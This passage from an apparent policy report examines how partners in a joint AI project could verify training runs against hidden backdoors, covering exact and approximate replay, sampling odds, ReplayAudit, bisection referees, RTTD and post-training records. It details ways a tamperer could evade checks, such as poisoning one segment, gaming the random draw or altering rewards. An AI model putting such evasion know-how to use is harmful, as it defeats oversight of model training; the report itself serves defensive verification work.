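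For now, a joint project would do best to replay most of its checked segments on a second cluster with the same type of chip, bought and run by another member. This would expose chips that had developed faults and tampering by the first cluster's operators, but not a flaw or backdoor that the manufacturer had built into every chip of that type. To look for one, the partners could pick matrix multiplications from the replay and recalculate them on an ordinary processor with a program like Hawkeye. Each recalculation takes under a minute for 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, so a hundred processors could check more than 150,000 a day.

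## How much of a run must be replayed?

A complete replay takes about as much computing as the original training, so the partners may prefer to replay a random sample of segments. Sampling is good at catching cheating that affects much of the run, but it is likely to miss a backdoor, which may need only one altered segment.

### The chance of catching a false segment

A segment is false if its recorded inputs don't lead to its recorded final state. Suppose the partners replay each segment with probability p, and k segments are false. They miss any given false segment with probability 1 − p, and all k of them with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

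P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| False segments | Chance if partners replay 1% | Chance if partners replay 10% | Share to replay for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 90% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 21% |
| 100 | 63% | nearly 100% | 2.3% |

A hired company that skips half of a thousand segments to save money would almost certainly fail a check that replays 1% of them, but an engineer could plant a backdoor with only one false segment. If the engineer swaps a checkpoint, the segment ending there is false, but every later segment was computed correctly from the altered weights and replays without a mismatch. The engineer could also train on undisclosed documents within a single segment. The 250 documents in the experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite would fit into one large batch, though they might work less well there than if they were spread across the run.

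A small chance of discovery can still deter someone if the penalty is large enough. In a model by Xia and colleagues, a cheater is caught with probability P, gains G if not caught, and loses L if caught. The cheater expects to lose overall if L is more than (1 − P)/P times G. With one false segment and a 10% sample, P is 10%, so the penalty must be more than nine times the gain. A hidden backdoor in a model that several governments rely on could be worth so much that no penalty would be large enough, so the partners should plan to replay nearly everything.

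Replaying a whole run needn't take as long as the original training. Training has to go in order, but once the checkpoints exist, different machines can replay different segments at the same time. At the speed measured on a single server, one H100 would need about 2.4 years to replay all of OPEN-1B, but a thousand could do it in less than a day. Donaghy and colleagues designed their audit for many volunteers who each check a few steps and together cover the run. A partner with a second cluster as large as the first could also replay each segment as soon as it ends, and finish shortly after the training does.

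Partners who share the work should divide the segments between them. If five partners each replay a random 20%, their samples overlap, and a single false segment has only a 67% chance of being replayed. If they split the run into fifths, someone replays every segment. But one of the five may be the tamperer's own government, which could report a match for a segment it knows to be false. Giving every segment to two partners removes this risk if only one partner is dishonest, but it doubles the computation.

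### Drawing the sample after the record is fixed

If the training party knows which segments the partners will check, it can tamper with the others. It must therefore send the partners a final hash that fixes every segment before anyone draws the sample. Otherwise, after the draw, it could replace a false segment in the sample with an honest one.

The partners also need to know that the draw was fair. If one of them picks the segments, the others can't tell whether it avoided a segment that its own agents had altered. A public randomness beacon solves this problem. One such beacon, drand, publishes new random numbers at regular intervals. Several organisations produce each number together, so nobody can predict or choose it unless enough of them collude. Xia and colleagues take the first number published after the seal and combine it with the record's final hash:

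seed = H(beacon number, final hash)

A fixed formula turns this seed into a list of checks, and anyone can repeat the calculation to confirm the list.

A training party could still get around the draw by preparing several versions of the record and using whichever one gets a favourable sample. With ten false segments and a 10% sample, one version has a 35% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of five versions passes is 88%. The partners should therefore accept only one seal for each part of the run and decide beforehand which beacon number will count. They should also treat a missing checkpoint as a failed check, or the training party could claim to have lost any that it doesn't want replayed.

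### ReplayAudit

ReplayAudit, which Xia and colleagues published in November 2026 for auditing outsourced fine-tuning, combines these steps. An outside provider fine-tunes a model for a client using LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. The protocol has five phases:

1. Before training, the client and the provider commit to the base model, the data, the settings and the rule for choosing checks.
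2. During training, the provider commits to every step and regularly saves the full training state.
3. After the last step, the provider seals the record.
4. The beacon number determines which steps the auditor will check.
5. The provider hands over the necessary checkpoints and batches. The auditor replays from the nearest earlier checkpoint to each chosen step and compares every state along the way.

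ReplayAudit also tries to focus its checks on suspicious steps. For each step, the provider reports the model's error and how far the weights moved, and the auditor ranks the steps by how unusual these numbers are. In the tests, about 80% of the checks went to the most unusual 15% of steps, and the auditor drew the rest at random from the remaining steps. An unusual number doesn't count as evidence of cheating, because a step passes or fails only on the result of its replay.

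In one test, Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights for 100 steps, saving a checkpoint every five steps. They falsified the reported error at step 19 and the reported size of the update at step 35, and skipped the update at step 51. The auditor sampled ten steps. The first seven passed, and the auditor stopped at step 35, where the provider had reported an update size of zero and the replay gave 0.085. Step 19 wasn't in the sample. Separate checks aimed at steps 19 and 51 caught both changes.

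Using matching hardware and software, Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 training steps on three models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every step was identical to the last bit. The deterministic software and record-keeping made training of the 7-billion-weight model 13% to 50% slower, depending on the length of the texts. Almost all of the slowdown came from the deterministic software.

They measured the savings from directed checks on a model with 1.5 billion weights, again over 100 steps. For each kind of cheating, they calculated how many checks would give at least a 90% chance of picking a false step, then timed a complete audit with that many checks.

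| Cheating | Random checks | Directed checks | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps with four times the approved step size | 37 | 12 | 49% less |
| Ten steps with four times the approved step size | 20 | 6 | 67% less |
| Five skipped updates | 37 | 46 | 38% more |

Directed checks took longer to find the skipped updates because none of these steps ranked among the most unusual 15%, so most of the checks went to other steps. The savings also depend on knowledge that a real auditor wouldn't have, because Xia and colleagues calculated the number of checks from the number of false steps and their ranking. When they replaced the reports for the false steps with ordinary-looking numbers, directed checks again did worse than random ones. Someone planting a backdoor would presumably try to make the altered steps look ordinary.

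Random checks were also a poor baseline. The 37 random checks took 265 seconds because the auditor replayed from a checkpoint separately for each one, often repeating the same steps. Checking every step this way meant replaying 395 steps, which took 766 seconds. At that speed, replaying the 100 steps once, in order, would take about 195 seconds, less than the 37 random checks took. A joint project should therefore sample whole segments and replay each one once.

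ReplayAudit's threat model excludes harmful data that the client has approved, collusion between the provider and the auditor, and side-channel leaks. In simulations, ReplayAudit detected none of the approved but poisoned data, as expected. The first two gaps are serious for a joint project, since a tamperer could plant documents before the partners approve the data, or work for the same government as an auditor. The working version also drew its random numbers on the auditor's computer instead of using a public beacon.

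### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

If a replay ends with different weights from the original and each side insists that its own result is correct, a third party could settle the dispute by repeating the whole calculation, but it would need its own cluster. A bisection game lets a referee settle it with one ordinary computer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes how some blockchain systems use this method, accepting results by default and starting the game only if someone objects.

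Suppose two sides have each computed a run with 1,024 checkpoints from the same starting state, and they disagree about checkpoint 1,024. The referee asks both for their hash of checkpoint 512. If the hashes match, the sides first disagree in the second half, and if they differ, there is a disagreement in the first half. Each round halves the range, so ten rounds leave a single segment. If the results first differ at checkpoint 700, the referee compares checkpoints 512, 768, 640, 704, 672, 688, 696, 700, 698 and 699, and finds that the sides agree on checkpoint 699 but not on 700.

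The same method works inside the segment. If the segment has 350 steps, nine more rounds narrow the dispute to a single step, and further rounds narrow it to a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication. The two sides agree on the inputs to that operation, so the referee can recompute it and see who is right. If the replaying party began from a recorded checkpoint, the dispute concerns only one segment, and the referee can skip the first ten rounds. This method requires honest machines to produce results that are identical to the last bit. *TAO* (2025) adapts the method to results that match only within a tolerance.

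Verde, which Gensyn described in 2025, applies the game to machine learning. A client gives the same job to at least two trainers and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, Verde first finds the disputed training step. Hashing a large model is slow (about 15 seconds on one computer for the weights and optimizer values of a model with 8 billion weights), but sending the hashes is quick. Each trainer therefore keeps a limited number of checkpoints, say 20, and sends all their hashes at once. The trainers then re-run only the part where the hashes first differ, saving 20 new checkpoints inside it, and repeat this until one step is left. For a run of 350,000 steps, this takes five rounds, compared with 19 if the range were halved each time. The re-running adds up to 1/20 + 1/400 + 1/8,000 and so on, or about 5% of the original training. With 100 checkpoints per round, it is about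 1%, but the trainers need more storage.

Verde then breaks the disputed step into its operations. For each one, the trainers list what the operation is, where its inputs came from, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. A Merkle tree over this list serves as the step's checkpoint hash, so a trainer can't change its account of the step during the dispute. The referee finds the first entry that differs. If the trainers name different operations, the referee looks up the right one in the model's definition. If they give different inputs, it traces the input back to the checkpoint, the data or an earlier operation. The referee recomputes the operation only if the trainers agree on the operation and its inputs but give different outputs. Gensyn estimates that this takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

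Verde uses an early version of RepOps, the library behind OPEN-1B, so that honest trainers get the same results on different chips. RepOps took 67% longer than ordinary software to train a language model with 1 billion weights on an A100, and 374% longer on the older, smaller T4. It took 126% longer to fine-tune a model with 8 billion weights on a larger version of the A100. Both RepOps and the ordinary software used 32-bit calculations in these tests. Frontier developers train in faster formats with fewer bits, which helps explain why OPEN-1B's slowdown was so much larger. This version of RepOps worked only on a single GPU.

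Verde guarantees the right result if at least one trainer is honest. If all of them run the same compromised software, their results agree and no dispute begins. An honest trainer must also be able to reproduce its own result every time, which may not be possible if a chip made a mistake during the original run. When the trainer repeats the step to list its operations, the chip may well work correctly. The new list then won't match the checkpoint hash the trainer submitted earlier, and the referee will rule against the honest trainer.

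### How often honest runs fail to match

Engineers call such unreported chip errors silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs. The paper also cites Google's estimate that it occurred once every week or two while training Gemini. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, in which corruption and other numerical problems caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5% of the total. Tracing them to seven servers took engineers from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million.

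Interruptions reveal only some of the errors. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes checks on calculations during 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance. The checks found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, and only three of the incidents had caused a visible failure. At that rate, one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have one about every 19 hours, or roughly 110 in a 90-day run. If the record has a thousand segments, as many as a tenth of them could fail an exact replay even though everyone was honest. The real share could be lower, since the rate at ByteDance fell as engineers removed the faulty GPUs.

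Testing chips beforehand doesn't prevent the problem. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 faulty GPUs at ByteDance and found that only a quarter of the faults had appeared before the GPUs went into service. About 40% appeared after roughly a year. Many faults affect only certain operations or ranges of numbers, so standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the faulty GPUs.

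Gaps in the record cause mismatches too. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, or 7,200 in 90 days. Their system keeps training while a failed group of machines restarts, so the amount of data in a step depends on which groups are working. If the log omits one group's absence, an honest step won't match when replayed. Zheng and colleagues found that a failed network card can also change the order in which numbers are added. The replaying party may also have installed the wrong version of a library.

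The replaying party's chips can also be faulty. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) lists faults in the checking equipment as a source of false alarms in a related test. ReplayAudit returns "inconclusive" if the auditor's program fails, but a silent error on the auditor's side would look like cheating by the provider.

### Telling a fault from tampering

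After a mismatch, the replaying party should repeat the segment on different machines before telling anyone the record is false. It should also replay a segment that matched earlier, to check that its own software hasn't changed. Then the training party should repeat the disputed segment on healthy machines and on the ones it originally used.

| Result of further replays | Likely cause |
|---|---|
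| A second replay matches the record | A faulty chip in the first replay |
| Many segments fail, each from its first step | A wrong library version, setting or cluster layout |
| Healthy machines agree with one another, and one of the original GPUs sometimes gives a wrong result | A faulty chip in the original run |
| The record matches only if the replay uses different data, code or settings | An unlogged change or tampering |
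| Healthy machines agree with one another, but nobody can reproduce the recorded result | Unknown |

A faulty chip in the original cluster can be hard to find because it may make errors only rarely. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the training that had triggered each alarm, some GPUs made the error every time and others only once in 100 million replays. Their system, SDCHunter, divides the cluster into two halves, gives both the same batch and compares hashes to find the group of machines that differs. It then replays the step on that group and on a healthy one, comparing every intermediate result until it finds the GPU responsible. ByteDance has used SDCHunter in 40 incidents, and it cut diagnosis time from days to less than an hour.

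Hardware faults also leave patterns that are hard to confuse with a backdoor. Lei and colleagues traced one incident to a single flipped bit in memory. In another, all the wrong numbers came from the same small part of one GPU, mostly in groups of four at regular intervals. Every fault they found recurred on the same GPU, seconds to days later. By contrast, adding poisoned documents to a batch changes the gradients of most weights at once, and no single faulty chip would produce exactly those gradients.

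The partners can see these patterns only in weights saved just after the error, because the error soon spreads through the whole model and the wrong numbers can't be recovered from a hash. They can compare those weights if the project keeps the full training state of every step for a few days and replays segments promptly.

Some mismatches will remain unexplained, and a tamperer can always blame a faulty chip, but false accusations are the more common danger. Suppose one run in ten contains a single tampered segment, while every run contains about 100 accidental hardware errors. Before anyone investigates, a mismatch has about a one in a thousand chance of being due to tampering. In a commercial system, a wrong verdict might cost a provider its deposit, but a government falsely accused of sabotage might leave the project, withhold its chips or accuse its partners in return. The partners may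 also suspect the accuser of inventing the mismatch. If most mismatches turn out to come from faulty chips, the partners may stop investigating them properly.

The partners can reduce false alarms by catching errors during training. Ordinary training already does some calculations twice, and Lei and colleagues built a system that checks whether the two results match. It slowed training by only 0.86%. When it finds an error, the engineers can remove the GPU and go back to the last good checkpoint. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes regular comparisons of hashes of the weights between groups of machines that should have had identical copies. These comparisons exposed one machine that was corrupting the arithmetic, as well as several software bugs.

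Replaying segments soon after they are trained also lets the partners repair the model without first agreeing on who was to blame. If they find a false segment within a day, they can return to the last checkpoint that everyone accepts and retrain from there, which removes the change whether a chip or a person caused it. If they find it only after the run has ended, they would also have to repeat all the later training.

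## Can an approximate replay count as evidence?

Most training runs don't repeat bit for bit, so anyone who replays one usually has to accept a near match. A near match is good evidence that the training party did roughly the training it declared, but much weaker evidence against a backdoor, because the change that creates a backdoor can be smaller than the rounding differences the check has to allow.

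### Proof-of-Learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed the method that most later work builds on. They wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a stolen model, and to check the work of untrusted computers that share a training run. The method has five steps:

1. The trainer saves the weights every k steps and records the settings, the examples in each batch and a hash of those examples.
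2. The verifier checks the starting weights. If the trainer says they were random, a statistical test shows whether they follow the stated distribution. If they came from an earlier model, that model needs its own record.
3. The verifier calculates how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and picks the largest moves in each pass through the data.
4. For each of these, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint, runs the k recorded steps and measures the distance between the result and the later checkpoint.
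5. The segment passes if that distance is no more than a threshold, δ.

Jia and colleagues chose to check the largest updates because honest updates tend to be small, while someone who forges a training record with little compute probably has to include a large one somewhere. This suits an ownership dispute, where the forger wants to use less compute than the original training did. Like ReplayAudit's directed checks, this method could miss a tamperer who does the real training and makes only a small change.

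The threshold has to be larger than the error in an honest replay but smaller than the distance between two models trained independently from different starting weights, or the check would accept an unrelated model. For a small image classifier, replaying one step gave an error of about 0.1% of that distance. Replaying the whole run gave an error of about 96%, even with the same starting weights and batches. PyTorch's deterministic mode reduced the whole-run error to 57%, but it lowered the model's accuracy by more than a percentage point and didn't help with a larger classifier. The verifier therefore has to replay short segments.

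### What fits inside the tolerance

A threshold can fall between those two limits and still be larger than the total change in the weights over a segment, because one segment usually moves the weights much less than the distance between two unrelated models. In that case, a verifier can't tell from the replay whether the segment contained the declared training, different training, or none. A rule of thumb in *Proof-of-Learning* sets the threshold δ to the average size of a few updates, which allows a difference of about one whole training step.

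*SciCheck* uses a stricter measure, dividing the error by the distance the weights moved during the segment. But if the tolerance were 0.5, a replay could miss the recorded weights by half that distance and still pass.

A single distance also doesn't show which weights differ or by how much. If rounding shifts each of a trillion weights by one millionth, the total distance is √(10¹²) × 10⁻⁶ = 1. Changing only 10,000 weights by 0.01 each gives the same total, although each of those weights has moved 10,000 times as far.

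The error tolerance also applies to each segment separately, because each replay starts from the recorded checkpoint. Rounding errors point in roughly random directions, so over a thousand segments they would add up to about 32 times the error in one. Deliberate changes can all point the same way and add up to a thousand times the change in one segment, unless later training undoes them.

Other researchers have since forged training records that Proof-of-Learning accepts.

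### Looking for traces of the declared data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for a check cheap enough to run on every segment. They wanted to establish which data produced a model, which they call Proof-of-Training-Data. Their test relies on the fact that a model does unusually well for a while on text it has just trained on. For a text d and a checkpoint W, they define a memorization score:

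M(d, W) = average error on held-out texts − error on d

Suppose the average error on held-out texts is 3.2 nats. Before the model trains on d, its error on d should be about the same, so the score is near zero. Just afterwards, its error on d might be 3.1 nats, giving a score of 0.1 that fades as training continues. If the training party declared its data truthfully, the average score for each segment's data should peak at the checkpoint that ends that segment.

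The verifier only has to run the model on a sample of the texts, without training it. If it samples 1% of the data from each segment, the new tests take 1.3% as much computing as the original training. The verifier can then replay only the segments that look suspicious. Choi and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens, and on published checkpoints of other language models with up to 1 billion weights. The effect was clearer in larger models, but weaker near the end of training, when the steps are small.

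The scores also put an upper limit on how much of the declared data the trainer could have left out. The test compares each text's increase in score over a segment with a threshold that 10% of held-out texts fall below. Texts that the trainer skipped should behave like held-out texts, so about 10% of them should fall below it too. If only 2% of the declared texts do, the trainer can have skipped at most about 20% of them. In simulations that left out 5%, 50% or 95% of the data, the test could distinguish even small omissions from none. This would help partners who suspect a developer of skipping safety data it had agreed to include.

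Secret additions are harder to find, because the verifier can't test for texts it doesn't know about. When Choi and colleagues added 50% more ordinary web text to a segment, or 5% more data as computer code, the weights moved unusually far and a replay confirmed the mismatch. Smaller additions to a few segments would escape detection, and they acknowledge that their method can't yet spot backdoors planted through small additions of data or small changes to the weights.

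The test falls far short of what a frontier run would require. If a run of 33 trillion tokens is divided into a thousand equal segments, each contains 33 billion tokens. In one segment, 250 poisoned documents of 1,000 tokens each would make up less than 0.001% of the data, thousands of times less than the 5% in the test.

Choi and colleagues also derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole data set, which would be worth adopting even in a project that uses exact replay. Changing one bit of one document completely changes the order, so a training party can't later claim to have used a slightly different data set. If the data arrive in stages, each stage gets its own hash and order. This technique doesn't work for reinforcement learning.

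*SciCheck* tested another lightweight kind of evidence, statistics about the gradients at each step. A program compared these with statistics from the verifier's own training run. The comparison caught strong tampering that affected every step, but only replaying segments could tell fabricated runs from honest ones. The whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model once, mainly because the verifier had to do its own run. The networks tested had at most 500,000 weights.

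### Replaying only the last layers

In *Pots*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to language models. In their protocol, Proof-of-Training-Steps, an auditor checks each training step as soon as the trainer finishes it. To save time, the auditor recalculates only the last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a score for each possible next token.

Because the backward pass runs from the output to the input, the auditor can find the last layer's gradient with the whole forward pass and only the beginning of the backward pass. A backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so this saves up to two thirds of the work. In the tests, checking a step was up to three times as fast as training it. The auditor compares the recalculated layer with the trainer's version and rejects the step if the distance between them is larger than honest runs normally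 produce.

Seddik and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights and poisoned part of a batch. One of their backdoors made the model refuse legitimate requests when a trigger appeared. After a single step with 10% of the batch poisoned, this backdoor worked 16% to 56% of the time, depending on the model. With 25% poisoned, it worked 69% to 88% of the time.

For three of the models, recalculating the last layer alone revealed the poisoning at about 10%. For the fourth, a version of Llama, it revealed the poisoning only at 50%, even though the 10% attack worked best on that model. Recalculating a few more layers improved detection.

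The protocol also caught trainers who hid one to three extra poisoned steps before reporting. It became less reliable when an auditor checked several steps at once, because the frozen layers no longer matched those of the real model.

This is still far from the sensitivity a joint project would need. In a batch of 94 million tokens, the same 250 documents would make up about 0.3%. The auditor also compares only the layers it has recalculated, so it would miss a change confined to the other layers. The protocol assumes that both parties have identical hardware, but partners with identical hardware and deterministic software could demand identical bits instead of accepting a near match.

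### What separates an honest record from a forged one

In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2025), Chang, Jiang and colleagues say that the forgeries that defeated replay-based checks still work. They argue that designers keep relying on intuition about what a forgery looks like, and they try instead to derive mathematically how forgeries differ from genuine training.

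Chang and colleagues use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In honest training, the data strongly determine the path of the weights. A forger who wants to use less compute than the original training run has to take a shortcut. Chang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, one class of shortcuts makes the path depend less on the data. In the other class, the data don't resemble real data. Either way, it should be harder to recover realistic training data from a forged set of checkpoints than from an honest one.

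In one test for image models, the verifier starts with a small set of artificial images and adjusts them until training on them moves the model from one recorded checkpoint roughly to a later one. The verifier then trains three new models on these images and measures their accuracy on real ones. If several parties claim the same model, the verifier accepts the claim of the party whose record gives the highest accuracy.

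Chang and colleagues tried six combinations of model and data set. With the largest sets of artificial images, the honest record's accuracy was always higher than the best forgery's, by 7% to 41%. With smaller sets, a forgery sometimes had the higher accuracy.

This test is useful for ownership disputes, but much less so for a joint project. A government might spend more on a forgery than the training cost, and the analysis assumes that no forger would. The test also picks the best of several competing records, while a joint project has only one. Most importantly, a tamperer who really trains the model on a few poisoned documents produces a training path that depends on its data as strongly as an honest one does.

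### Comparing the work of several providers

Hengrui Jia, who co-led the work on *Proof-of-Learning*, later worked on a method for detecting backdoors. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, Replicate Training To Detect (RTTD), for a client that rents computing from several cloud providers, some of which may be malicious.

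One provider trains the whole model in short sub-runs, returning the weights after each. For some sub-runs, the client also sends the same starting weights, data and instructions to the other providers. Each provider uses its own random seed, so even honest results differ by more than rounding. But honest providers all train the model on the same task, while a malicious one also has to teach it a backdoor. The method assumes that malicious providers don't cooperate and that each uses a different backdoor, so their models should differ from the honest ones and from one another.

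RTTD compares models using a measure called Zest, which is based on behaviour rather than weights because two models with similar weights can behave differently. For each of a set of reference images, Zest hides different parts of the image and records how the model's output changes. It then fits a linear formula that shows how much each part affects the output. The numbers in these formulas form a signature for the model, and Zest measures the distance between two models as the distance between their signatures.

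In the main experiments, eight of 16 providers were malicious, each with its own backdoor. Sixteen models make 120 pairs, of which 28 contain two honest models. The client doesn't know which pairs those are, but it assumes at least half the providers are honest, so it looks for the 28 distances closest together in value. A statistical test then shows whether a provider's smallest distances to the others belong to this group.

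Across 15 experiments with image classifiers, RTTD correctly labeled 239 of 240 providers (99.6%) as honest or malicious. The abstract describes this figure as the share of malicious providers identified, but the detailed results show that RTTD identified all of them and wrongly flagged one honest provider. It also correctly labeled five providers that fine-tuned a language model to sort news articles by topic. RTTD did not flag honest providers who continued training a model that already had a backdoor before the sub-run.

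The statistical test needs about six honest providers, whether the total is eight or 22. With five providers, Jia and colleagues switched to another test, which made no mistakes, but they admit they chose its cutoff to fit their results. With three providers, two of them honest, there was only one honest pair, so there was no group to find. They solved this by giving each provider the same job five times and treating the results as 15 models. RTTD then identified the malicious provider, even though that provider returned the same backdoored model every time.

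Replicating m sub-runs of k steps on n providers adds m × k × (n − 1) training steps. If the malicious provider alters only one step of a run with T steps, the chance that the client has replicated the sub-run containing that step is m × k/T. Jia and colleagues point out that later training may remove a backdoor inserted early, and that the provider doesn't know when training will end.

### Would this work between states?

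Several parties to a joint project could each repeat the training, and RTTD would let them use different chips and ordinary software. But some of RTTD's assumptions fit rival cloud companies better than governments.

RTTD needs a trusted client, which supplies the data and instructions, sends out the jobs and compares the results. In a joint project, whoever prepares the data may be the one tampering, and poison in the shared data would reach every cluster. The partners can at least share the work of comparing results, since each can calculate the distances from the weights the others return.

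Collusion is also more plausible. Two allied governments could agree on one backdoor, or one government could have agents in several countries' data centres. The tampered models would then be unusually close together. Jia and colleagues warn that RTTD may make many mistakes when there are at least as many colluding providers as honest ones, and it could wrongly flag the honest partners. Exact replay with a referee needs only one honest party.

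Even without collusion, Forethought's plan for a project with nine founding states would require at least six of them to be honest and eight extra copies of each segment they checked. Checking the whole run would therefore take nine times as much computing as training alone, or 15 times as much with three clusters that each repeat the work five times. Partners also know the training schedule, so a tamperer could wait for the final segments, when little training remains to erase the effect.

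The biggest gap is between classifying small images and training a frontier model. Zest works only for models that choose from a fixed set of categories, and Jia and colleagues know of no equivalent for models that generate text. They assume that any backdoor changes a model's overall behaviour, and in their tests it did, even when the backdoor itself barely worked. But a model with a trillion weights may be able to learn a narrow response to a rare trigger while behaving almost normally on everything else. When Jia and colleagues made the step size ten times larger, the honest models also drifted so far apart that RTTD could no longer find them.

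### How small a change each check can see

Su and colleagues later tested an attacker that knew the rules of each check and adapted its changes to them. It got past Proof-of-Learning, Proof-of-Training-Data and RTTD in at least one setting each, but never past their own system, OVIG. OVIG compares gradients instead of weights. It looks at the whole spread of the differences instead of one total, so that many small differences can't mask a few large ones. Before training starts, Su and colleagues run the same honest training on different GPUs to measure how large the differences normally are. OVIG then treats any larger difference as tampering.

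OVIG added 14.3% to the total computation and rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest results when the training set-up stayed the same. If that rate held for each of a thousand segments, a run could still average up to five false alarms. OVIG also needs an honest majority among its auditors, and the tests covered only the post-training of existing models. It is meant to catch only changes that make a visible difference to the gradients, and not direct tampering with the optimizer values.

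*TAO* narrows the tolerance further by setting a separate one for each operation, based on mathematical limits on rounding error and on measured errors. A small difference then has less time to grow before someone checks it.

| Check | Small changes caught in tests | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Training-Data | 5% of a segment's data left out, or 5% added from another source | A few added documents |
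| Proof-of-Training-Steps | 10% of a batch poisoned, for most models | Changes to layers the auditor doesn't recalculate |
| RTTD | A backdoor taught during a sub-run of 1,500 to 2,000 steps | The same backdoor on most clusters |
| Exact replay | One changed bit | Poison in the declared data |

In the common 32-bit format, the smallest possible change to a weight is about one part in ten million. An exact replay detects a change that small even if it affects only one weight out of a trillion, but an approximate replay has to accept differences at least that large in nearly every weight.

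A joint project that plans ahead has little reason to rely on approximate replay for its main run, since determinism on one type of chip adds little overhead. Approximate methods are more useful for nondeterministic runs and for replays on another vendor's chips. In these cases, the partners should check one step at a time and compare individual operations where they can. A difference far outside the tolerance would justify an investigation, but a match would not rule out a small backdoor.

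## Can post-training be re-run from a shared base model?

Replaying post-training requires more recording and checking than replaying pretraining, because much of the data comes from people, tools and the model itself during the run, whereas pretraining data exist before it starts. A partner can still repeat the updates exactly and, with the right software, regenerate most of the model's text. It has to take human judgements and the reactions of live users from the record, because it can't repeat them.

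The members of a joint project might train one base model together and then each repeat the post-training on their own computers. Post-training has the most direct effect on what a model refuses, whom it obeys and how it uses tools, which makes it an obvious place to tamper. Post-training has also usually cost much less than pretraining, though the gap is closing.

### How much post-training costs

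Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the computing used to build Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The base model with 32 billion weights took 1.12 million GPU-hours, including a first round of fine-tuning on examples of reasoning. Turning it into the finished reasoning model took another 97,000, or 8% of the total. Post-training the ordinary assistant took 7,000. If nine members each repeated the reasoning model's post-training from one shared base, they would use about 82% less computing than if each trained the whole model.

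Reinforcement learning takes a larger share in other projects. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that when a fixed budget is split between pretraining and reinforcement learning, the best share for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% for models with 50 million weights to 28% for models with 680 million. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, an announcement from the coding software company Cursor, reports that 85% of the computing behind the finished model went into additional training and reinforcement learning on top of Kimi K2.5, a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot. At that share, nine members would save only about 13% by sharing the base.

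Reinforcement learning's share of the training computation can also understate its share of chip time. Epoch AI, a research organisation, assumes that reinforcement learning uses 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning.

### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on prompts with example answers, and the updates work as they do in pretraining. The open post-training system described in LMSYS's *Miles v0.1* (2026) uses the same training program for fine-tuning as for reinforcement learning, but leaves out the part that generates text. The record needs the same items as for pretraining, plus which tokens count towards the error, since developers often train only on the answers. The ReplayAudit tests have already replayed fine-tuning bit for bit.

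But the example answers often come from another model. For Olmo 3, generating training data took 4.9 million GPU-hours on AMD chips. A replay of the fine-tuning takes these data as given. An engineer could generate ten answers to each question and keep the one that best suits their government. If the record contains only the kept answers, nobody can see this selection. The record should therefore also include the rejected answers, the filtering rule, and the model, prompt and seed behind each answer. A partner can then regenerate a sample of the answers and apply the filter itself.

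### Preference training

In preference training, people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers often use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). For each pair, training reduces

−log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

where y₊ is the chosen answer, y₋ is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference in scores into a probability. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the reward model gives an 88% chance that a person would prefer it. Reinforcement learning then trains the main model to write answers with high scores. Direct preference optimization, which Olmo 3's developers used, skips the reward model. It trains the main model on the pairs directly, using a frozen earlier copy for comparison.

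A partner can replay either method exactly from stored pairs. The record must include both answers, the choice, the instructions given to the labellers, an anonymous code for each labeller, and the weights of the reward model or the frozen copy. But the labelling can't be repeated exactly, because the same person may choose differently next week. The partners can instead ask a second group to label a random sample of the pairs. If the two groups agree on 75% of pairs overall but only 40% of those about one country's foreign policy, someone should look into how the project chose and instructed the first group.

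In DeepSeek's method, the model being trained also grades attempts at tasks whose answers can't easily be checked. The grader therefore changes with every update, so the record has to include the written assessment behind each score and the version of the weights that produced it.

### Reinforcement learning

A rollout is one recorded attempt at a task, including the model's text, any commands it runs and their results. In the method DeepSeek uses, called GRPO, the model attempts each task several times, and the update depends on how each reward rᵢ compares with the others:

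Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If one of four attempts succeeds and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, A is 1.73 for the successful attempt and −0.58 for the others. If an engineer changes the second reward to 1, A for that attempt rises from −0.58 to 1, and training makes a failed attempt more likely.

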